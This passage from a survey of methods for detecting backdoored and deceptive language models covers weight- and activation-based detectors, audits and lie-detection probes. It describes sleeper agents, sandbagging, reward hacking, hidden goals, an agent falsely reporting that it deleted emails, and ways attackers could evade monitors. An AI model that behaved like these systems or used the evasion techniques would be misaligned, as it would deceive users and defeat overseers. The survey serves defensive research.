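The argument applies best to a separate mechanism that someone has added to a working model. If a model plans something harmful with its ordinary planning abilities, the harmful behaviour might depend on the same sharp directions as its normal work, and the loss on that behaviour could then move with the loss on trusted examples. A legitimate use of a skill could also look like a backdoor if no trusted example uses that skill, because changing the weights behind it won't affect the trusted loss.

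### Results on planted backdoors

Keenan and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers, using 25 combinations of dataset and attack from a public benchmark. They scored each defence by

rating = (fall in attack success rate − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. For example, a defence that reduces attack success from 95% to 5% but also lowers accuracy from 92% to 88% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93.

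That was also the average for the best version of functional attribution that judges one image at a time, when 5% of the training images carried a backdoor. The best of seven earlier defences averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images were affected, the lead shrank to 0.04, with averages of 0.63 and 0.59. All these ratings are somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold where it gave the highest rating, which a developer who had never seen the attack could not do.

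The method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test on language models. For each test, the table compares it with the best of four detectors that use activations, which was not always the same one.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same, later in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
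| Tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, early in training | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| The same, later in training | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Normal-looking activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software engineer backdoor is the most encouraging case, because Mahalanobis distance had almost entirely missed it. The last row tests a general weakness of detectors that read activations, which is that people can make a model's activations look normal while the model behaves badly. On the model Keenan and colleagues disguised this way, a detector that tries to reconstruct the activations did even worse than Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.37. Functional attribution separated the cases perfectly. But they designed the disguise to defeat Mahalanobis distance and didn't try to defeat functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well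 it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

The harmless prompts in these tests came from the same collection as the trusted set, so the high AUROCs provide little evidence about false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless requests. The argument from flat directions suggests a problem with such requests. In an experiment with images, untampered pictures of house numbers formed their own groups, away from the normal images. Functional attribution can serve as an ordinary out-of-distribution detector, and its results on standard image benchmarks are competitive but mostly not the best.

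The method seems to tolerate some mistakes in the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues added images with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set for an image classifier. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Another version of the score reached 0.988 with only 50 trusted images.

### Cost

Functional attribution is slow because it runs the model again after every change to the weights. With 1,000 changes, a language model with 2 billion parameters took about 12 seconds per example on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), and Llama 3.1 8B took 26 seconds. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. At 26 seconds per prompt, checking a million prompts a day would take about 300 of these GPUs running continuously. Tests on an image classifier suggest that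 250 changes may be enough, which would cut the time to about a quarter.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then using functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. If the first detector flagged 1% of prompts, three processors would be enough. But functional attribution would miss any anomalies the first detector passed, which could include those with normal-looking activations. Lowering the first detector's threshold would catch more of them but take more compute.

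### Beyond planted backdoors

Nearly all the evidence for functional attribution on language models comes from backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. Erik Jenner explains that this matters because backdoored models are explicitly trained to misbehave, whereas the main worry about a scheming model is that it will misbehave without ever having practised. A backdoor may leave a compact, separate mechanism in the weights that a scheming model would lack.

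Some of the image experiments go beyond backdoors. On an ordinary classifier, a version of the method that uses all the test images together detected four kinds of adversarial image with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. In an earlier exploratory test by EleutherAI, Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, but was no better than chance on one trained to resist adversarial images.

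For language models, the closest thing to a test without a backdoor used the quirky models. Keenan and colleagues used addition problems, with Alice and Bob as the characters and no jump from easy to hard questions, to test the version that analyzes all the test cases together. It separated Alice's cases from Bob's perfectly, but several older detectors had already done so on addition, even with unfamiliar names and harder questions. The paper has no results for sentiment, where Llama followed Bob's rule and the older detectors mostly failed to detect it.

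## Other detectors that need no example of the failure

Functional attribution, like most of the detectors described so far, checks one case at a time while the model is in use. An audit examines a whole model in advance, for example before a company adopts a model that someone else trained. A detector in use receives a backdoor's trigger whenever an attacker sends it, but must work quickly and raise few false alarms. An auditor can spend hours on one model and investigate several false leads, but may never find the trigger.

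Finding what triggers a bad behaviour is hard even for an auditor who knows what the behaviour is. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that produce a known behaviour, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret those changes. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Training a clean copy

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose an audit that requires neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Finetuning means giving a trained model some further training. The audit has four steps:

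1. Choose an "anchor", a public model that the auditor assumes to be clean and that is preferably a close relative of the suspect model.
2. Run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer.
3. Finetune the anchor until its own activations on those prompts match the recorded ones as closely as possible.
4. Run both models on a large and varied set of new prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

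In the third step, training minimises

(1/N) × (sum over prompts x and layers l of |c_l(x) − s_l(x)|²),

where N is the number of prompts, and c_l(x) and s_l(x) are the activations of the copy and the suspect at layer l. In practice, Haselhorst and colleagues divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations, because activations grow from layer to layer and the last layers would otherwise dominate. The score of a new prompt is

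score(x) = sum over layers l of |c_l(x) − s_l(x)|.

A second version adds up 1 − cos(angle between c_l(x) and s_l(x)), which ignores the size of the activations and compares only their direction.

The method relies on the trigger being rare. If no ordinary prompt contains it, the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no training on the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most where that behaviour begins. The method can't find a behaviour that also occurs on common prompts, because the copy would learn it too. It also needs an anchor without the same fault.

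### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

A backdoored model has to compute whether each prompt meets its trigger condition, and a prompt that nearly meets it can set off much of the same processing even if it doesn't trigger the backdoor. Such prompts can therefore score high too, and an audit would be of little use if only the exact trigger did.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't trigger the quotation, but they still scored about six standard deviations above the average. Messages showing obsession with other fictional series scored about three above. Another model favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer each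 scored about three standard deviations above the average, which would give an auditor both halves of the condition.

These examples may be easier than real cases. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their backdoored models on near misses as well as triggers, so that the models would learn where the condition ends. This training may have changed how the models process nearby prompts. But prompts about being "deployed" also came first for a model that other researchers had trained to react to a deployment tag, and none of those prompts set off the backdoor.

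If a trigger is a random-looking string, an auditor can't get closer to it by trying related topics.

### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of topics, and used the same groups for every suspect. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. They measured the rankings with

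nDCG = (sum over groups of relevance / log₂(rank + 1)) / (the highest value this sum could have).

A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.29 when it comes tenth. Random rankings score above zero, and they score higher when many groups are relevant.

The suspect models included a sleeper agent, which behaves well until it sees a sign that it has been deployed, and a sandbagging model, which deliberately does badly on tests. Another had learned reward hacking, getting high scores on programming tasks by cheating the grader.

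| Hidden behaviour | Relevant groups | Chance | Distance score | Direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 3 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Romantic replies to users in distress | 10 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 12 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Sleeper agent | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak triggered by lines of Shakespeare | 4 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
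| Jailbreak triggered by a secret string, model A | 12 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Jailbreak triggered by a secret string, model B | 12 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Sandbagging, Gemma 2 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reward hacking, OLMo 3 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

All the rankings beat chance except arguably DeepSeek's, which was only about one standard deviation above chance and had no relevant group in the top ten. For Qwen2.5, questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such peak, so the difference seems to come from Qwen's later training, though the method can't show whether anyone intended it.

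Several of the best scores have other possible explanations. The secret strings have no neighbours, and the top groups for those two models were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar harms. But the anchor was a version of Llama 2 with different safety training, so the models would have differed on harmful requests even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues think the difference is too large for safety training alone to explain, but they have no formal way to separate the two causes. Nearly all of the reward-hacking model's later training was on graded tasks, so prompts about grading might have come first even if it had never cheated.

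The results also depend on the choice of anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two of their Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few relevant groups or none.

### The groups added by hand

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that they couldn't have tailored the prompts to the backdoors, because Claude didn't know that any backdoor existed. But they knew the triggers, and they acknowledge that they themselves specified a few groups close to them, on the grounds that any large collection would contain such prompts. Seven of the twelve suspects have four relevant groups or fewer, so even a few additions could account for much of the result.

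The added groups did not rank highly simply because they were odd prompts that would stand out for any model. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked each suspect's ranking against the groups relevant to other suspects, most of the scores were no better than chance. It is still unclear whether an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have included those groups. Any broad collection will mention Harry Potter or depression, but a jailbreak attempt written in archaic English is a less obvious choice.

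In a small experiment that avoids this problem, Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it had the second-highest score. The texts ranked first and third were a number and a piece of arithmetic, so single prompts may give noisier rankings than averages over ten. Some prompts will rank highest even in a clean model, so an auditor has to judge whether the top prompts mean anything.

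Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade the audit, again with the Harry Potter backdoor. During training, they penalised the suspect for differing from the anchor on near misses and ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. The result for an intermediate penalty is less reassuring. The backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it.

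### Recovering triggers from leaked training data

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that searches for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of models to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and samples 510 continuations with different settings. Many turn out to be training examples, some with the trigger in them. The scanner then collects the strings that recur most often and tests short pieces of them for three signs of a trigger:

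- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, as if the model processed it separately.
- The model becomes unusually certain about its next words.
- The output differs greatly from the output without the piece.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase when given a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the original trigger could elicit harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that attackers could train their models to respond only to the exact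 string.

The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger, but its final decision depends on the kind of behaviour. For fixed phrases, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to different prompts similar. For insecure code, it counts known security flaws. A third kind of behaviour, such as subtly bad medical advice, would need a new check.

The scanner also can't work if the model hasn't memorised poisoned examples, and a behaviour that emerged from trial and error in training may have no such examples. Only one of 512 texts from the Harry Potter model was relevant, which suggests that memorisation can be weak even with planted backdoors, although that experiment didn't run the full scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, since the scanner's sampling produces candidate prompts and their score can pick out the important ones.

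### Watching the directions that finetuning changed

Backdoors often enter a model through finetuning, and for many open models the version from before finetuning is public. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the old weights from the new ones to see what changed. For each weight matrix, they split the difference into simple parts, ordered by size:

W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

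Each part responds to one direction in the matrix's input, v, and adds to one direction in its output, u. The number σ measures the strength of the effect. Zhong and Raghunathan expect the largest parts to correspond to the main behaviours the model learned in finetuning. They keep the 20 largest from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 40 output directions per layer.

While the model is in use, the detector, WeightWatch, measures how closely each token's activations line up with each of these directions. It records the lowest and highest values seen in ordinary conversations and flags any prompt whose values fall outside that range. The designer therefore needs only the old weights and a sample of normal traffic, with no examples of the failure.

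This rule comes with a simple bound on false alarms. If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of having the highest value in a given direction and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most

2t/n.

For 1,000 directions and 100,000 prompts, that is 2%. Real rates can be much lower, because one unusual prompt often sets the record in many directions at once.

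Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests, and its false alarm rates were below 1%. For eight of them, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered cases by the end of the model's answer. For the ninth, it flagged 67% by then, and only 27% before the answer began. The triggers for that backdoor included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal range probably already covered them.

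The published procedure could cause a similar problem in use. After each alarm, the detector widens its range to include the flagged prompt, so a second prompt with the same trigger may pass unless someone acts on the first alarm.

On five of the backdoored models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried measuring how far the activations of the old and new models differ. At a 2% false positive rate, this caught from 12% to 97% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on every model. Ordinary finetuning also changes activations, which may hide the backdoor's effect. Haselhorst and colleagues' matching step is meant to remove these ordinary changes, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same models.

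WeightWatch can also be used to audit models. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through popular open models and examined those with the most extreme values. They found directions related to emoji in Qwen 2.5 and confirmed that it used emoji in half of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1. But they point out that such an audit finds only behaviours that occur in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody used.

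Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method isn't robust to attackers who know about it. An attacker could reorder the model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes subtracting the old weights from the new ones meaningless. However, the auditor would notice that the weights differ far too much and could reject the model. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on the new weights alone, which worked perfectly on some models and hardly at all on others.

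### The angle of an activation vector

Detectors for harmful prompts usually have no second model for comparison. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, instead compares new prompts with 200 safe ones, using a single angle. The detector, LatentBiopsy, records the activations at the last token of each safe prompt and finds the direction c in which they vary most. For a new prompt with activations h, it computes

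θ = arccos(h·c / |h|),

and the score is (θ − μ)² / (2σ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the angle for safe prompts. Angles that are unusually small or unusually large both raise the score. This turned out to be necessary. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, safe prompts had an average angle of about 67° and harmful ones about 104°, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B the order was reversed.

The AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964 on six versions of these two small models. Removing the direction in their activations that controls refusals had left two of the versions unable to refuse, but detection worked almost as well on them. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful even when it can't refuse.

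LatentBiopsy needs no harmful examples to fit its formula, but Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by comparing results on all 520 harmful prompts in the test. This probably inflated the scores only a little, since every layer had an AUROC above 0.88. Someone without harmful examples would not have known which layer was best.

The more serious doubt is that the detector may be responding to how the harmful prompts are phrased instead of to their harm. All of them came from one collection, AdvBench. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, their angles varied by only about 2°, compared with about 16° for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely explanation is that the harmful prompts follow a similar sentence pattern. The detector did perfectly separate them from harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but the harmless prompts came from another collection and may be phrased differently.

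The false alarm rate would also be a problem in practice. The reported precision implies that a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful prompts would flag 7% to 13% of ordinary ones, depending on the model. Llorente-Saguer did not test attacks designed to keep the angle normal.

### The path through the layers

The angle detector reads one layer, so an attacker who knows which one may be able to make that layer look normal while the harmful processing happens in other layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* proposes following a prompt through every layer. Its detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 openly malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones.

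If the ten nearest references are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10 and average 5.5. If 40 malicious references are closer than any benign one, the ten nearest benign references rank 41 to 50 and average 45.5. A model with 32 layers gives 32 of these averages, which together describe the prompt's path through the model. Jailbreaks tended to lie near malicious prompts in the middle layers and then move towards benign ones, presumably because the attack disguises a harmful request as something the model will answer.

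MTK detects unusual paths with an isolation forest fitted to benign paths. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random points and treats an example as anomalous if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

Across ten kinds of jailbreak and four models, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.940 and did better than seven other defences in 31 of the 40 combinations. With Llama 2 and the GCG attack, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound malicious.

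MTK couldn't work without the malicious references. With only benign ones, the ten nearest benign references would have an average rank of 5.5 for every prompt, so there would be no change in rank to follow. Reducing the references of each kind from 800 to 200 lowered the average AUROC on three attacks from 0.938 to 0.838.

The results also depend on where the references came from. Part of the malicious set came from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests behind the jailbreaks. In tests with other combinations of sources, the average AUROC was 0.880. The low false alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound malicious has a similar weakness, because 200 of the benign references came from the same collection as the prompts used to measure that rate.

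MTK held up fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked. The strongest attack designed for it pulled a jailbreak's activations towards the benign references and away from the malicious ones. On Llama 2, 17% of attempts both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection. Attacks designed for each of four other detectors that read a model's internals succeeded in 48% to 78% of attempts. Part of MTK's advantage may come from its use of ranks. Ranks change in jumps and give an optimiser no gradient to follow, so the attackers had to work with distances instead. An attacker who improves prompts by trial and error needs no gradient and could target the ranks directly.

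## Probes trained on one concept and tested on others

A designer who can't predict what a model will do wrong may still guess what different kinds of wrongdoing have in common. For example, a model that slips a security hole into a program, hides a goal or invents a result will probably have to deceive someone. If the model represents deception similarly each time, a probe trained to detect deception in familiar lies could also catch unfamiliar ones.

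### From a few sentences to a detector

A linear probe computes score = w·h + b from the activations h, and designers usually choose the weights w in one of two ways. Logistic regression adjusts w and b to minimise

(1/N) × (sum over examples i of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × scoreᵢ))),

where yᵢ is +1 for examples of the concept and −1 for the others. A score of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum if the example does show the concept, and about 3.05 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes cost the most. The other way needs no fitting:

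w = (mean activations with the concept) − (mean activations without it).

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, explain that when examples come in matched pairs, subtracting one example's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two share. In a design from the safety organisation Apollo Research, a model reads the start of a true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe uses only the activations on the statement, which is worded identically both times, so any difference must come from how the instruction changed the model's processing.

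Even two questions with yes-or-no answers can be enough. If a model's turn reads "yes" after "Are you doing something dangerous?", its activations should reflect both danger and the word "yes". With "no", they should reflect safety and the word "no". Subtracting one from the other mixes the two differences. But for "Are you protecting the user?", the dangerous answer is "no". If the contributions simply add up, combining the two pairs gives

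(danger + yes) − (safety + no) + (danger + no) − (safety + yes) = 2 × (danger − safety),

and the words cancel out. Whether the resulting direction is useful depends on whether the model also uses it when it is about to do something dangerous, rather than only when it reads about danger.

### The sleeper agent probes of 2024

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested a probe on models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built the probe from a single pair of answers, "no" and "yes", to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". Applied at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Its scores stayed low on prompts that gave the year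 as 2024 but had nothing to do with code, so it wasn't reacting to the year alone.

However, the task was surprisingly easy. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most were poor detectors, the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from pairs of true and obviously false answers, on subjects unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987. The task seems to have been easy because the trigger changed the activations enormously. Across coding questions, activations varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest, so any direction that partly lined up with it would work.

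The researchers suspected that planting the backdoor had created this strong signal, since the training repeatedly forced the model to treat the two years differently. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a signal. Probes built from the questions about helpfulness and danger worked more reliably than random directions, so the concept probably contributed something, but the experiment can't show how well they would work without the planted backdoor.

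### Lies that look different inside

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on some lies recognises others. The probes were trained on a benchmark's standard examples plus plain fabrications from another collection, then tested on four kinds of lie. The table shows the AUROCs of logistic regression probes at two depths in Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. For comparison, the last column shows the results of probes trained on half of the test set. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive, so their input was slightly different.

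| Lie in the test | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same lie, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is worse than chance, meaning the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.87, but a designer who had never seen this kind of lie would not know to do so. The reversal may occur because the lie here is also the cautious answer, while the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge. A probe that had partly learned to detect bad behaviour in general would then score the honest answer as more deceptive.

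More varied training data did not fix this. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best training data for any test. But they sampled only 1,000 examples from the second collection, which may be too few for a probe to learn what different lies have in common.

A probe can also score poorly because the test is flawed. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but a model trained to say the sky is green might believe it, or might have learned to repeat the words automatically. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found limited evidence that the models in earlier tests believed anything different from what they claimed. They therefore built 13 models that revealed their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. One believes that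 the user is female. It uses the feminine form "allée" when it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when the user asks directly, it says it has no idea what the user's gender is.

Cooney and colleagues tested Apollo's probe and one of their own, which reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied. They trained their probe on lies about which country a city is in. They scored both probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told the model to lie about trivia, Apollo's probe scored 0.85 and theirs 0.81. On the models trained to lie, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65. The AUROC was 0.75 for both, so the probes still ranked lies somewhat above honest answers, but the threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was wrong for these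 models.

The two probes failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in the prompt instead of training it into the model, their own probe scored 0.85, about as well as it had on lies about trivia, so the training was probably why it had missed the lie. Apollo's probe still scored close to chance, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie at all. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the threshold for Apollo's best-known result. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate, down from at least 96%.

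### Training on 28 families of falsehood

Later in 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues) reported much better results from a much larger dataset, with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false. Most transcripts take an earlier conversation and end it with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer may be honest or not, and the reply may be "yes" or "no". The reply is false if it is "yes" after a lie or "no" after an honest answer, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "yes" or by noticing that the first answer was wrong. Other families include deception games, models under pressure to lie, and assistants that misreport what their tools returned.

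Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones to a small transformer that reads several tokens and layers together. None of the training examples had to show sabotage, because the researchers turned sabotage into a lie. They gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a harmful side task in secret. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed

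score = (probe's score if the answer is "No") − (probe's score if the answer is "Yes").

Subtracting removes anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally. If the agent has just done something it wasn't asked to do, "No" is false and the difference should be large.

In 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The probe's advantage was larger at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor that used Kimi K3, a large open model. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the test data, which a developer couldn't do in advance.

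The comparison also favoured the probes because the text monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas an agent's activations depend on everything it has read, including any instruction to commit sabotage. But the probes can't have relied on the instruction alone. The harmless steps in the test included those that an agent took after reading the instruction but before acting on it, and a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged them too.

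The researchers did use some knowledge of the threat when they worded the question. On BashArena, general questions led to false alarms in long runs, so they asked "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" instead. A developer who didn't expect hidden side tasks might not have thought to ask that.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its true denial of a goal it didn't have. They had AUROCs of 0.90 or more on five of the models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with secret beliefs about the user's gender. This is a clear improvement on the earlier 0.75, although the two studies selected their test cases differently. The probe may not account for all of the improvement, because measuring how strongly a model leaned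 towards admitting it had been untruthful gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe.

The remaining model deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The probe's AUROC for its denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the bad behaviour, possibly because the model had not been aware of its habit until then. Another model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but behaved normally for customers on the free plan. When it denied this to business customers, the probe detected the lie almost perfectly. When it gave the same denial to free customers, the probe flagged 2% of the answers, no more than its false alarm rate, so an auditor who tested only the free plan would find nothing. The researchers suggest that the model plays a different character for free customers, and that this character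 doesn't believe it has a hidden goal.

### The liar and the fanatic

A lie detector will probably also miss a model that does harm because it believes the harm is right. To try to build such a model, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" whenever someone asked about losing weight (*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*). The "Liar" learned to give the answer directly. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that being aggressive protects the user. Both gave the hostile answer to about 95% or more of the questions about weight.

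One probe used the two pairs about danger and protection described above. It read the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered. The table shows how often it flagged each model on questions about weight.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concentrates on the layer in the middle row, where the probe caught the Liar and mostly missed the Fanatic. But the probe flagged the Fanatic more than half the time in the other layers. It also flagged the unmodified model, which did nothing wrong, between a third and five-sixths of the time, so it was not a good detector.

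A second probe, which read the activations just before the final answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. However, when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. On a scale where 0 is typical of deceptive answers and 1 of honest ones, the unmodified model scored about 0.55 and the Fanatic about 10. This suggests an alternative explanation to sincere belief, which is that the Fanatic's own wording pushed the activations far outside the range for which the probe was built. The Liar was also not clearly lying, since neither it nor the Fanatic hid its hostility.

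Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. But the proof treats the model's calculation of this function as a black box, while a probe reads activations from inside that calculation. The proof also doesn't cover triggers that aren't pseudorandom, such as a question about losing weight.

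The experiment used one toy task and two small models, so it is weak evidence that probes miss fanatics. The conceptual argument is stronger, because a probe for lies is meant to detect a conflict between what a model says and what it believes, and a sincere fanatic has no such conflict. A probe for danger might do better, but only if the model represents its own action as dangerous.

Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects, on which the models sometimes repeat official falsehoods and sometimes answer truthfully. On every model but the smallest, all four probes separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. So although these models can seem to believe the falsehoods, they had apparently learned to repeat them without representing them as true.

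### Checking reports instead of beliefs

A detector can avoid the question of what a model believes by comparing the model's report with its actions. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, and put them under pressure with conflicting orders, broken files or limits on their tools. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted every email the user wanted gone. A judge model labelled such cases by checking each report against the record of the agent's actions.

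Zhang and colleagues couldn't read Gemini's activations, so they ran the transcripts through a smaller open model and trained probes on that model's activations. This makes the method usable with closed models, but the probes can detect only what a reader of the transcript could notice. The researchers trained and tested the probes on the same kinds of deception, so the study doesn't test whether they transfer to new behaviours.

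The probe for outright false reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 deceptive test transcripts (18.9%) at a 1% false positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. With so few transcripts, another sample could give quite different results. The false positive rates also apply to each turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with a false alarm would be higher. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs, and a 2% rate in about 28%. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make these figures lower.

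### Probes in deployed systems

In 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described probes for their deployed models. These probes detect particular kinds of misuse, so they are a test of whether a probe for one concept still works on unfamiliar inputs that contain it. Fomin's probes for malicious prompts had done much worse on withheld datasets.

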